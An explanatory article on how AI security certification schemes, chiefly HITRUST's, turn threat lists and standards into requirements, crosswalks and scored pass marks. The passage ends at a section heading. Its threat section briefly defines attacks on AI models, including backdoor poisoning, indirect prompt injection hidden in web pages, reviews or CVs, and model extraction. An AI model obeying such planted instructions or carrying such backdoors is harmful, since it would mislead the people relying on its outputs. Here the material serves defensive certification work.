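# How certification schemes derive AI security requirements and set their pass marks

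## How a certification scheme turns threats and standards into requirements

An AI security certification scheme is a set of rules under which an organisation can earn a certificate showing that its AI system, product or way of managing AI meets a list of security requirements. Customers rely on these certificates because few can inspect every supplier themselves, and some laws recognise the certificates. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, the general term for any procedure that shows a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements.

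Certification of ordinary information security is decades old. AI needs additional requirements because a machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker can change the model's behaviour or copy the model by planting false examples in the training data or by sending the finished model enough well-chosen inputs. These attacks can succeed without breaking into any computer, so requirements that deal only with break-ins miss them.

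### From a list of threats to a certificate

Building and running a scheme takes seven steps.

1. Fix the scope: the systems, versions and sites that a certificate covers.
2. List the threats. A scheme can publish a threat register, a fixed list of the threats that its requirements address, as the US certification organisation HITRUST does. It can also leave each applicant to write a threat model, which is an account of what needs protection, who may attack it, how, and which measures answer each attack.
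3. Collect controls from authoritative sources. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. An authoritative source is an external standard, guideline, law or threat catalogue from which the scheme draws or justifies its requirements.
4. Write the requirements, each of which puts a control in a form that an assessor can judge.
5. Publish a crosswalk, a table showing which parts of the scheme correspond to which parts of other documents.
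6. Assess the applicant's evidence.
7. Apply a threshold: the score, level or set of met requirements at which the applicant gets the certificate.

A scheme's owner can also work in the reverse order, starting from an existing list of controls and attaching threats to it afterwards. The finished table looks the same, but the threats then only justify requirements that somebody had already chosen, and an attack for which the old list had no control can be left out without anyone noticing.

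Writing the requirements and setting the threshold leave the most to judgement. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs available in parts of cryptography. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. A scheme can therefore hardly require proof that a model resists manipulation. Instead, it requires measures that are expected to help, such as a filter, a test before each release or a named person in charge. Schemes have even less outside support for the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends on the application, so a scheme that builds on their work still has to choose its own pass mark.

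### Who assesses, and what the certificate covers

In a self-assessment the applicant examines its own evidence, while in a third-party assessment an independent person or firm does. That assessor may be separate from the body that issues the certificate. In accreditation, an accreditation body checks that a certification body is competent and impartial, which gives no direct information about any applicant's systems. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is a standard for accrediting the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

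Certificates also differ in what they cover. Some cover a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to handle a subject such as security. Such a certificate means that the organisation has a working process for finding and treating risks, but not that a particular model has a particular protection. A product certificate covers a named product, usually in a named version. A certificate for a deployed system covers the product as it runs in one place, with its settings, users and data connections.

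An AI product can differ greatly from the system in which it is deployed. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the application around a model can allow attacks that would not be possible on the model alone, for instance by giving it access to a company's private documents. Two firms can also buy the same model, but only one may turn on the limits that keep outsiders from copying it.

### The threats that recur

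Seven threats appear repeatedly in the lists that schemes use. The definitions here are somewhat simplified from those of Vassilev and colleagues.

Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker controls part of the training data (data poisoning) or alters the model itself (model poisoning). The attack may make the model generally worse or give it a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces behaviour the attacker has chosen. Large web datasets are exposed because their publishers often distribute only a list of addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

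Evasion happens once the model is in use. The attacker modifies an input so that the model produces a wrong output. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign.

Prompt injection works because applications send the developer's instructions and outside text to the language model through the same channel. An attacker can therefore write text that the model follows as an instruction, overriding the developer's. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or a third party who hides the text in a web page or email that the model later reads (indirect injection).

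Model inversion uses a model's answers to reconstruct a representative example of a class in its training data, such as a typical face for a given label, rather than the original records. Membership inference, a related attack, reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can breach privacy if the data came from patients with a rare disease.

In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by querying it and using the answers to work out details of its design or parameters, or to build a substitute that performs about as well. This is often a step toward another goal, since knowing a model's inner workings helps attackers prepare stronger attacks on the original.

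Denial of service makes a system slow, unavailable or too expensive for its legitimate users. A flood of requests can cause it, and so can a few inputs that need an unusually large amount of computation.

A supply chain compromise enters through something the developer took from someone else, such as a software library, a dataset or a ready-made model. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public code repository under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The installer for PyTorch's pre-release version fetched the fake package for five days, according to the incident record in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

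These categories overlap, so the number of threats on a scheme's list is a poor measure of how much the scheme covers. For example, a ready-made model with a backdoor is a case of both model poisoning and supply chain compromise. Researchers have found backdoors that survive the buyer's own further training.

### The documents that schemes draw on

Organisations can be certified against only some of the authoritative sources. ISO/IEC 27001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for an information security management system in any kind of organisation, and certification bodies issue certificates against it. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI management systems. According to the overview *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard's annex has 38 controls, on matters such as data governance, bias and suppliers, while technical security controls remain under ISO/IEC 27001.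 An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that its holder has protected a model against theft.

An organisation can bring AI into its existing security management by treating AI components as assets. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a guide from a community of software security practitioners, lists the assets to include: training, validation and test data, model parameters, training settings, and the documentation of models and experiments.

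NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers security as one of several qualities of trustworthy AI. It organises the handling of AI risk under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It provides useful structure and shared language, but an assessor could not tell from the framework alone whether a particular defence is good enough.

Schemes turn to three other sources for the attacks themselves. One is NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, which supplies definitions and a classification. The current edition, from March 2025, introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction. Vassilev said in a presentation that the index should make it easier to refer to individual attacks precisely and to develop products that check compliance. In June 2025, NIST recorded an error on the index's first page, to be corrected in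 a later update.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues what attackers do. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration, with specific techniques under them. It also includes mitigations for the techniques and case studies of incidents and exercises. Each technique is labelled feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps people writing a scheme to tell a laboratory result from an attack that has happened. MITRE (2026) has also begun to write code that re-enacts attacks, starting with scenarios such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

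Finally, OWASP addresses developers. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is a short list of the main risks in software built on large language models, with advice on preventing each. Its AI Exchange is a longer catalogue, in which *Input threats* groups evasion, prompt injection, data extraction, model theft and resource exhaustion because the attacker carries out each one through inputs to a running system.

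Schemes gained a further source on 14 October 2026, when ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, four years after work on it began. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent reference page, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, covering what the attack is, what it may lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life. The page's commentary adds that the standard largely leaves aside accidents, design flaws and insiders, and that it covers threats to the system's owner but not harm that the system's users may do to others. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance that schemes can borrow from, not a list of requirements to certify anyone against.

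### One requirement: a limit on query speed

A limit on how fast anyone may query a model is a good example of a requirement because it is simple to state but its value is hard to judge. A scheme might require the operator to restrict the number of queries that each account can send to the model in a given time.

A limit on queries helps because many attacks work by trial and error. Copying a model takes many pairs of inputs and answers. An attacker who wants to fool a model without knowing its inner workings sends an input, looks at the answer, adjusts the input and tries again. The limit makes both attacks slower and more expensive.

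MITRE links limiting queries to 16 techniques and sub-techniques, including model extraction, model inversion, membership inference, denial of service, running up the operator's costs, and crafting and testing adversarial inputs. The list omits data poisoning and supply chain compromise, which both do their damage before the first query arrives. It also omits the crafting of adversarial inputs by an attacker who has the model's full parameters and can experiment on a private copy, where the operator's limit doesn't apply.

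Prompt injection is also absent, though authoritative sources disagree on this. Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, include a cap on total queries among the measures that may make direct prompting attacks harder. Both positions are defensible, because a cap slows an attacker who is still searching for a prompt that works but does nothing against a finished prompt, which needs only one query. Attackers can also develop prompts on openly available models, and some of these work on closed ones. In an indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need to query the model, because the victim's own request brings in the hostile text. A scheme that lists prompt injection among the threats addressed by a query limit can therefore cite NIST, but the limit covers only a small part of the problem.

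Even where the limit clearly applies, its strength depends on details that the wording leaves open. At 60 queries a minute, one account can still send 86,400 a day, and ten accounts can send 864,000. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits meant to prevent extraction. Against denial of service, the limit works best when the attack relies on the number of requests. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes that case, a flood of normal or simple requests, and notes that attackers may also exploit the rate limits themselves, automatic scaling and pay-per-use billing. A limit that only counts requests won't stop a short prompt that sets the model on a long, looping task. A tight limit also inconveniences legitimate users, which gives operators a motive to set it high.

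### What a crosswalk entry means

Once a scheme has set its requirements, it usually provides a table showing how they correspond to other documents. Applicants hope this means that work for one certificate will count towards another. Whether it does depends on what the scheme claims in each row, which is often very little.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for making these links explicit. In the paper's terms, a plain crosswalk records only that two items are related. For example, a row might link a standard's control on identity governance to the account management control in NIST SP 800-53, the US federal catalogue of controls. The row doesn't show whether the two controls are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a precondition of the other, so the reader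 has to compare both documents to find out.

Their more exact style uses five relations from set theory, and another style uses a looser relation, "supports". The definitions in the table are theirs. The last column follows from those definitions, provided that whoever made the table compared the meanings of the two items, not just their wording.

| Entry linking A to B | Meaning | Does a firm that meets A also meet B? |
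|---|---|---|
| Plain crosswalk | A and B have some relation | Unknown |
| Equal | A and B are the same in content | Yes |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | Yes |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | Only in part |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content that the other lacks | Only in part |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | No |
| Supports | A helps to achieve B, in whole or in part | Unknown without more detail |

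Two requirements can belong together in a crosswalk even when meeting one does not satisfy the other. In an invented example, Document A contains the requirement "The operator limits the queries per minute from each account, and reviews the limit every year." Document B has "The operator limits the queries per minute from each account, and alerts staff when an account appears to be copying the model." A crosswalk would rightly pair them, since both are about query limits, but the correct entry is "intersects with" because each also requires something the other does not. A firm that allows 60 queries a minute and reviews the figure every January, but has no alert, meets Document A and fails Document B. If Document B dropped the clause about alerts, A would become a superset of B, and the same firm would pass both without changing anything.

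The relation also depends on whether the comparison is based on wording, meaning or practical result. Scarfone and colleagues give two NIST outcomes on access control that differ in word order and in having "users" in one and "individuals" in the other. The two only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" have the same sense in their documents. An "equal" entry is still a comparison of texts, not firms. If two standards both call for "a suitable limit", one assessor may accept a figure that another would reject.

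Applicants need to take the most care with "supports". A further label can mark the supporting item as one example of how to reach the goal, an integral part of it, or a step that has to come first. A query limit, for instance, supports the goal "the operator makes the model hard to copy" as an example. A firm could pursue that goal by other means, and a limit alone may not reach it. Most set relations convert automatically into this looser style; a subset, for example, becomes an integral part. "Intersects with" does not convert, because an overlap between two items does not show how one helps the other. An expert has to review the pair again, or the entry becomes a plain crosswalk.

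Empty cells also prove little. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record the strongest direct relations and leave out tenuous ones, so an empty cell may mean that the scheme has a gap or that the mapper thought the relation too weak to record. They also advise mappers to document who the table is for and why each relation is included. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) provides a standard format for publishing these relations.

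Linking a requirement to the threat it addresses is a separate task from linking one document to another. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives no way to map the components of a particular technology to catalogued threats and countermeasures. Each publisher devises its own method. MITRE uses a single relation, "mitigates", and adds a sentence of explanation. RAND, a US research organisation, has a table that lists each control with the threats it mitigates and the reason it is relevant. For example, the table lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users as a control against model theft and other threats.

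HITRUST's working certification scheme has a draft requirement on limiting the rate of queries. Under the heading "Discussed in which authoritative AI security sources?", the entry cites specific bullet points in three items from OWASP's 2023 list: model denial of service, model theft and excessive agency (the risk that a model has more power to act than its task needs). This crosswalk only records where OWASP discusses the measure. An applicant who meets the requirement has done something that OWASP recommends against each of those risks, but would have to read the rest of OWASP's advice to find out how much more it recommends.

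## How HITRUST derived its 44 AI security requirements

The query limit is one of up to 44 requirements in HITRUST's AI Security Certification, which began in November 2024. HITRUST publicly lists the documents it drew on, the kinds of material it discarded and the passages it cites for individual requirements, so outsiders can check much of the derivation.

HITRUST writes the requirements, accredits the firms that assess applicants and issues the certificates. It is best known for health care compliance but now works in many industries. Its AI requirements belong to a larger catalogue, the HITRUST CSF, which combines controls from many laws and standards. HITRUST offers three general assessments against this catalogue, called the e1, i1 and r2. The e1 has its own 44 requirements (the match with the number of AI requirements is a coincidence), and the i1 has 182. The r2 certificate lasts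 two years, while the other two last one.

Applicants can take the AI assessment only in combination with an e1, i1 or r2 assessment, because HITRUST holds that assurance about a model means little without assurance about the application, cloud services and data centre that support it. The combined assessment has up to 88 requirements with an e1 and up to 226 with an i1.

### Who can obtain the certificate

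HITRUST certifies providers of AI systems that are in operation. These providers include application providers, which offer products with AI in them, and platform providers, which supply AI services for other firms to build on. A developer can't certify a model or program on its own, because HITRUST does not certify software that is "built but not installed". A customer also can't certify an AI product that somebody else runs.

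HITRUST gives four examples to show who qualifies. A software vendor that sends online customer reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o and turns the output into a structured report qualifies because its own system calls the model, even though it neither trained nor tuned that model. A social media company qualifies with a model it trained to check posts against its rules, and so does a loan company whose rule-based program advises a human loan officer. An online job board does not qualify because its staff upload CVs by hand to a chatbot's web page, with standard prompts, to decide which applicants go forward. HITRUST considers this an AI-enabled process but not an AI-enabled IT system.

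The boundary therefore depends on technical integration, not on the potential harm. A hidden instruction in a CV could mislead the job board's chatbot, just as one in a review could distort the vendor's report, and the person harmed might lose a job. HITRUST compares this to ordinary online software, where a customer can't obtain a certificate on the supplier's behalf. That makes sense for the chatbot's own defences, which the job board doesn't control, but it leaves the job board's procedures without any AI security certificate from HITRUST.

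### Thirteen threats from 22 documents

HITRUST began with threats, comparing 22 documents that discuss them: three from OWASP, three from the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), two from NIST, seven from companies and seven from other bodies, including MITRE, ISO/IEC and Harvard Kennedy School. The companies are Microsoft, IBM, Databricks, Snowflake, HiddenLayer, Anecdotes and StackAware. The documents date from August 2019 to September 2024.

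HITRUST then removed threats unrelated to the security of deployed AI systems and threats that face users of AI in general. The remaining 13 threats, in five groups, form its threat register.

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Availability attacks | Denial of AI service |
| Input-based attacks | Prompt injection; evasion; model inversion; model extraction and theft |
| Poisoning attacks | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
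| Supply chain attacks | Compromised third-party training datasets; compromised third-party models or code |
| Threats inherent to language models | Confabulation; disclosure of sensitive information; excessive agency; harmful code generation |

The top four groups contain the seven recurring threats defined earlier, with poisoning and supply chain compromise each split in two. The language-model group is more unusual for a security register because its threats can do damage without an attacker. In confabulation, for example, a model confidently gives a false answer. HITRUST worries that people will rely too heavily on such answers, and that firms are connecting language models to sensitive data and tools that can take actions.

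The relevant threats depend on the kind of model. Rule-based systems apply if-then rules that experts wrote. Predictive models learn from past data to classify or forecast, while generative models produce text, images or code. Prompt injection and the four language-model threats concern generative models. Data poisoning can affect predictive and generative models, which learn from data, but not handwritten rules. Any of the three can contain compromised third-party code, and a flood of requests can overload any of them.

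### From threats to requirements

For the countermeasures, HITRUST compared 21 documents. Twelve of them were also on the threat list, so the derivation used 31 different documents in total. The nine new documents include Google's Secure AI Framework and guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

HITRUST applied its two earlier filters again and added a third, which removed measures against general threats to IT systems, such as source code leaking from a misconfigured repository, because the e1, i1 or r2 deals with those. This filter is reasonable only because nobody can take the AI assessment without one of those assessments. Its weakness is that HITRUST removed the same measures for everyone, although an e1 applicant has 44 general requirements to make up for them and an i1 applicant has 182. Two firms that meet identical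 AI requirements can therefore have very different general security protections.

The 44 requirements fall under 12 topics. The numbers below follow the specification's list of individual requirements. HITRUST's summary table has the same total but divides the requirements somewhat differently, with six under development and five under robustness.

| Topic | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threat management | 3 | Threat modelling; security testing |
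| Governance and oversight | 3 | Defined roles; a way for humans to intervene |
| Development of AI software | 8 | Version control; checks on the origin of AI assets |
| Legal and compliance | 2 | Review of constraints on the use of data |
| AI supply chain | 3 | Due diligence on AI providers |
| Model robustness | 3 | Data minimisation; less precise outputs |
| Access to the AI system | 7 | Rate limiting; restricted access to models |
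| Encryption | 2 | Encryption of stored AI assets |
| Logging and monitoring | 3 | Logs of inputs and outputs |
| Documentation and inventories | 4 | Inventory of deployed AI systems |
| Filtering and sanitising | 4 | Input filters; output filters |
| Resilience | 2 | Backups; incident response for AI |

By a rough count, only eight of the 44 requirements directly change what a model learns, accepts or returns. These are the robustness and filtering requirements and the rate limit. Most of the others apply established security practices, such as backups and access control, to models and training data. This fits NIST's account of the state of defences. An assessor can check whether a firm backs up its models much more easily than whether an input filter will stop the next attack.

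An applicant rarely faces a free choice among these requirements. Three questions determine which ones apply: what type of model the system uses, whether confidential or regulated data went into its training, tuning or prompts, and whether the model's design and parameters are the organisation's own secret. Every applicant gets 27 base requirements. A predictive model adds nine, and a generative model adds those nine and five more. HITRUST gives these totals for a system with one type of model:

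| Model type | Neither sensitive data nor a secret model | Sensitive data only | Secret model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Predictive | 36 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Generative | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

A firm that runs an openly available language model on public documents would have to meet 41 requirements. If it then let the model look up clients' confidential records while answering, the total would rise to 44. An applicant with several models must meet the requirements for the most demanding one. HITRUST says that sensitive data adds three requirements, but its totals rise by only two for a predictive model.

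HITRUST lets an applicant rely on its AI provider's assessment results for some of the 44 requirements. It classes 21 as partly inheritable and four as fully inheritable. Some such arrangement is necessary because a firm that buys access to a model can't clean the data somebody else trained it on. The applicant can inherit results only if the provider has had the same requirements assessed and takes part in HITRUST's inheritance programme.

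### Does agreement among documents show that a threat matters?

HITRUST treated consensus and heavy discussion in its sources as signs that people generally consider a threat to be high risk or high impact. If documents omitted a threat or barely covered it, HITRUST took this as a sign that people generally do not. It did not aim to cover everything in its sources. It also compared documents to reduce its own staff's subjectivity and personal bias.

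Agreement among the threat documents is good evidence if their publishers worked independently. If ten teams report prompt injection but nine of them mostly relied on the tenth team's report, their agreement amounts to little more than one piece of evidence. The 22 threat documents come from 17 publishers, since OWASP and ENISA supplied three each and NIST two. It is unclear how much the publishers borrowed from one another, but borrowing is normal in this kind of work. HITRUST's register also compiles other people's lists, so a later scheme that counted it as a 23rd source would gain almost no new evidence.

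The amount of discussion about an attack is also only loosely related to its danger. An attack can interest many researchers and still be rare outside laboratories. MITRE's labels show whether attackers have used a technique or it is merely feasible, which a count of documents can't show.

A threat's omission from the documents is even weaker evidence about its risk. New attacks appear in few documents because they are new, so a method that treats omission as a sign of low risk will tend to miss them. AI agents, systems that use a language model to take actions through software tools, are an example. In the 2024 specification, HITRUST treated agents as one kind of "language model tool", alongside plugins, and the threat most directly about them was excessive agency. By October 2026 it had added further coverage of agents. HITRUST anticipated this difficulty, arguing in the specification that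 standards that change infrequently can't keep pace with AI.

Consensus among the documents did not decide every requirement. HITRUST's account of its method does not specify how many documents must include a threat or measure for it to count as agreed. The requirement to define roles and responsibilities for AI cites only one of the 21 documents, the UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HM Government*. The requirement is sensible, but HITRUST must have included it on its own judgement.

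Commercial interests are another concern. Companies wrote seven of the 22 threat documents and five of the 21 on countermeasures, and a security vendor benefits when buyers take the threats its products address seriously. Companies also advised HITRUST directly through its AI Assurance Working Group, formed in March 2024 according to HITRUST's *Cybersecurity Press Releases and Advisories*. The nine members whom HITRUST names include one from Databricks, one from Microsoft and two from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Databricks and Microsoft had each written one of the threat documents, so their views could enter the process twice. Cloud companies may also benefit from inheritance, which gives applicants a reason to buy from a provider that HITRUST has already certified.

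HITRUST cites commercial documents separately from authoritative ones, so readers can partly check whether vendors shaped its requirements. Without the commercial documents, the requirement for threat modelling would still have support from CISA, the UK government and ENISA, and the requirement for security testing would still have support from two OWASP documents and guidance from the NSA and ENISA. Nine of the 13 threats also fit attack types that NIST describes. Vendors evidently didn't invent these parts of the scheme, but they could still have influenced the wording or led HITRUST to leave something out. Readers can't detect either from a list of citations.

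HITRUST has several answers to these objections. Its sources had different purposes and audiences, and it interviewed the people who wrote several of them. HITRUST said at the launch that its own staff designed the controls. They consulted working groups that included enterprises as well as cloud, AI and security companies. Optum and Johnson & Johnson, for example, had members in the AI Assurance Working Group. HITRUST also calls the assessment "not exhaustive" and tells organisations to go beyond it where their situation requires.

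It argues more broadly that the industry already has plenty of AI standards but lacks a reliable way to check whether firms carry them out. A list of widely recognised threats is a defensible starting point for such checks. Wide agreement is a fair reason to put a threat on the register, even if some sources copied from others, but a lack of agreement is a poor reason to leave one off. HITRUST partly makes up for omitting less recognised threats by requiring applicants to look for threats themselves.

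### The applicant's own threat model

Each requirement has a standard entry in the specification. The entry gives the requirement's wording and splits it into "evaluative elements", the separate points an assessor checks. It then gives suggested tests, the requirement's place in the HITRUST CSF, the passages in other documents that discuss it and the threats it addresses. The entry also shows when the requirement applies and whether an applicant can inherit it.

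HITRUST lists the query limit as "Model Rate Limiting / Throttling", under access to the AI system. Of the three OWASP risks the entry cites, excessive agency is the least obvious match. A limit can't prevent a model with too much power from taking a wrong action, but it can reduce the number of wrong actions before somebody notices.

The three requirements on threat management ask applicants to repeat, for their own systems, the kind of work that HITRUST did for the scheme. HITRUST attaches a plain question to each:

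- Identifying threats: "What can go wrong and where?"
- Threat modelling: "What are we doing about it?"
- Security testing: "Are the countermeasures working?"

To meet the requirement on identifying threats, an organisation must list the AI threats relevant to its system before it deploys a new model, at least every six months after that, and whenever a security incident involves the system. It records each threat in its own threat register, with a description and the parts of the system affected.

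The threat modelling requirement has seven elements. Three require the organisation to evaluate its exposure to each threat, identify the countermeasures it already has, and identify any others it needs, given its risk tolerance and the system's risk category. The other four require it to do this work when it finds a new threat, before it deploys a new model, at least every six months, and after a security incident related to the system.

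To meet these requirements, the vendor that summarises customer reviews could record indirect prompt injection in its register, because anyone can post a review and the model reads every one. The component concerned is the channel that feeds reviews to the model. In the threat model, the vendor could rate its exposure as high, note that it already filters inputs, and decide that it also needs a check on finished reports. If it did this in January, it must repeat the exercise by July. If it replaces GPT-4o with another model in April, it must repeat the exercise before the new model goes live.

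HITRUST places the threat modelling requirement in its framework's risk management domain, under "Performing Risk Assessments". The requirement applies to every AI applicant, whatever the model type. An applicant can't inherit it, because the application provider and its AI suppliers must each do the work independently. Besides the three authoritative documents, the entry cites Google, HiddenLayer and Anecdotes.

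These requirements make up for gaps in HITRUST's register only if the applicant searches thoroughly for threats. One suggested test has the assessor sample the applicant's threat register to confirm that it identifies all AI-specific threats. A sample can show that the entries are complete, but it can't reveal a threat that the applicant never entered. The assessor needs other knowledge to find missing threats, such as HITRUST's 13 threats or experience of similar systems.

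Finding an additional threat doesn't change which HITRUST requirements apply either, because the three questions about model type, data and secrecy still decide that. As worded, the threat modelling requirement obliges the vendor to identify the missing check on its reports, but not to build it. The security testing requirement calls for tests at least once a year and before new models or major infrastructure changes, and it obliges the organisation to act on the results. A weakness found in those tests therefore puts more pressure on the applicant than one that appears only in its threat model.

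### What has changed since 2024

The 44 requirements entered the HITRUST CSF with version 11.4.0 in December 2024. Several of their source documents have since changed. HITRUST used the 2023 edition of NIST's work on adversarial machine learning, which the 2025 edition has replaced, and version 1.1 of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which now has a 2025 edition. MITRE has continued to update ATLAS. ISO/IEC 27090 did not exist when HITRUST compared its sources.

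When a source document has a new edition, HITRUST can map its existing requirements to that edition or change the requirements. Mapping is quicker. HITRUST (2024) said AI tools let it add and map sources "faster and more accurately than ever", but gave no accuracy figures. It had still mapped few of the documents it used for the AI requirements. The threat list marks four of 22 documents as part of the framework, and the countermeasure list marks three of 21. The lists differ on whether ATLAS is part of the framework, though the release notes for version 11.4.0 include it among the refreshed sources.

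Four more versions followed between April 2025 and May 2026. With version 11.8.0, HITRUST (2026) added a mapping to OWASP's 2025 list, which applicants can select as part of their assessment. The same announcement describes two changes to the e1 and i1 requirements, on transporting storage media and reviewing third parties, but neither is specific to AI.

A larger change came with version 11.9. *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates* (Catugal, 2026) reported in October that the AI assessment now has 55 AI-specific requirements, eleven more than in 2024, and that the new version adds coverage of AI agents. The requirements address "more than a dozen" threats, which could still mean the original 13. The article doesn't list the new requirements, so the higher total doesn't show how much protection against misuse of agents has improved.

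HITRUST also planned to use version 11.9 to revise its general requirements, because attackers can use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in any IT system, including one that contains no AI. HITRUST said the announcement of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had brought wider attention to this trend. The proposals in its *Request for Comment AI Enabled Vulnerability Identification Changes* covered five requirements for the e1, fifteen for the i1 and r2, and seven for the r2 alone, in areas such as vulnerability management and incident response. By July 2026, HITRUST had received more than 70 comments from assessors, assessed organisations and organisations that rely on the certificates. Starting from a change in what attackers can do, then asking for criticism of specific wording, lets HITRUST respond to a new danger before many standards have described it.

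In 2024 HITRUST planned to use version 12 of its framework to address the risks it had set aside for users of AI. Version 12 was due in the second half of 2025, but in October 2026 the latest version was still 11.9. The planned requirements could apply in any HITRUST assessment and would cover matters such as staff training and acceptable use policies, the measures most relevant to the job board whose employees paste CVs into a chatbot.

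## How HITRUST scores the requirements and sets its pass marks

A HITRUST assessor scores each requirement out of 100 rather than marking it met or missed, and the applicant gets the certificate if certain averages of those scores are high enough. For the AI requirements, the passing average is 83 in one form of the assessment and 62 in the other. The two forms use different scales, and for many applicants the marks are almost equally hard to reach. An applicant can reach either one while ignoring several requirements completely.

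### Five levels of maturity

The scores measure control maturity, which is how fully a firm has written down, carried out, measured and managed a control. HITRUST adapted its five maturity levels from PRISMA, a method for reviewing security programmes that NIST published in 2007. HITRUST (2020) argued in its scoring guide that a plain yes or no gives a poor picture of risk. Auditors ask whether a control is well designed and whether it keeps working over time. The Policy and Procedure levels roughly cover design, and the other three cover operation.

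| Level | What the assessor looks for | Points in an r2 or ai2 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule from management that makes the control mandatory | 15 |
| Procedure | Steps that tell staff how to carry it out | 20 |
| Implemented | The control at work across the systems and sites in scope | 40 |
| Measured | Regular checks on whether the control works | 10 |
| Managed | Action on what those checks find | 15 |

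The weights come from the 2020 guide, and Vanta, a compliance software company, lists the same weights for the r2. HITRUST's *Requirement Scoring Calculator* offers both current and "legacy" versions, so HITRUST has changed its weights at least once. Measured and Managed get 25 points together because, in HITRUST's view, a firm can't manage what it doesn't measure. HITRUST scores them separately because some firms measure a control and then do nothing with the results.

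In the e1 and i1, only the Implemented level counts, and it is worth all 100 points. The r2 requires scores for Policy, Procedure and Implemented, and the applicant decides in advance whether to add Measured and Managed. Those two levels carry 25 of the 100 points, so an applicant that leaves them out can score at most 75.

### How evidence becomes a score

At each level the assessor judges what HITRUST calls strength and coverage. Coverage is the percentage of a requirement's evaluative elements that the firm has addressed. Strength means something different at each level. For Policy and Procedure, it depends on whether the firm has put the rule or the steps in writing. An unwritten practice earns at most 25%, even if staff understand and consistently follow it. For Implemented, strength is the share of in-scope systems or sites where the control operates.

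Strength at the Measured level depends on who measures the control and how. The weakest measurement that counts is a periodic check by the people who run the control, and the strongest is an independent metric tracked over time against a stated target. At the Managed level, the assessor counts how many of three features the firm's risk treatment process has: involvement of suitable managers, a way to track issues and decisions, and attention to cost, risk and the organisation's mission.

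A table for each level, which HITRUST calls a rubric, combines strength and coverage into a rating. In HITRUST's worked examples for the Implemented level, the weaker of the two sets the rating. A control that meets every element but runs on three of four devices, for instance, gets 75%. HITRUST (2023) gives these bands:

| Percentage achieved | Rating | Share of the level's points |
|---|---|---|
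| 0–10% | Non-compliant | 0% |
| 11–32% | Somewhat compliant | 25% |
| 33–65% | Partially compliant | 50% |
| 66–89% | Mostly compliant | 75% |
| 90–100% | Fully compliant | 100% |

The threat modelling requirement, with its seven elements, shows how this works. Suppose the vendor that summarises customer reviews has a written policy covering all seven. Its written procedures explain only four, and in practice it carries out six, having skipped the review that was due before it changed models. It gets:

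- Policy: 7 of 7 is 100%, so it earns all 15 points.
- Procedure: 4 of 7 is 57%, so it earns half of 20, which is 10.
- Implemented: 6 of 7 is 86%, so it earns three quarters of 40, which is 30.

The total is 55. In an assessment that scores only implementation, the same work would earn 75.

The bands hide some differences and exaggerate others. The vendor would get the same rating for carrying out five elements as for six. More seriously, anything from 90% up counts as complete, so a weakness can disappear from the score before the requirements are averaged. In an example from the 2026 version of HITRUST's Assessment Handbook, a company's policies require staff to document, test and approve changes to an application, an operating system and a database, but its network policy leaves out testing. Coverage across the four averages 91.75%, so the Policy level gets full marks.

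### The two AI assessments

An applicant that adds the AI requirements to an e1 or i1 takes the ai1 assessment. The assessor scores only implementation, and the average across all applicable AI requirements must be at least 83. An applicant with an r2 takes ai2, which also scores policies and procedures and has a pass mark of 62. As in the r2, Measured and Managed are optional.

To get the AI certificate, a firm must also earn the underlying certificate. HITRUST groups its requirements into domains, such as access control or incident management, and each domain must average at least 83 in an e1 or i1 and 62 in an r2. According to HITRUST's advisory on the launch, a firm that passes the underlying assessment but misses the AI mark keeps its general certificate and gets a "validated only" report, without certification, for the AI part.

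HITRUST (2024) explains in its FAQ that the domain averages in an r2 include the AI requirements, while those in an e1 or i1 leave them out. An r2 applicant with poor AI scores could therefore score below 62 in a domain and lose the general certificate as well.

The ai1 is also more lenient about suppliers. With an e1 or i1, HITRUST lets the applicant exclude an outside service provider, and then leaves requirements that are wholly the provider's responsibility out of the average. The review vendor could exclude OpenAI, for example. In an ai2 it would need evidence about OpenAI's part, from direct testing, another audit or inherited results. HITRUST says r2 holders who can't get this evidence can take a separate e1 with an ai1 attached.

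### Are 83 and 62 the same mark?

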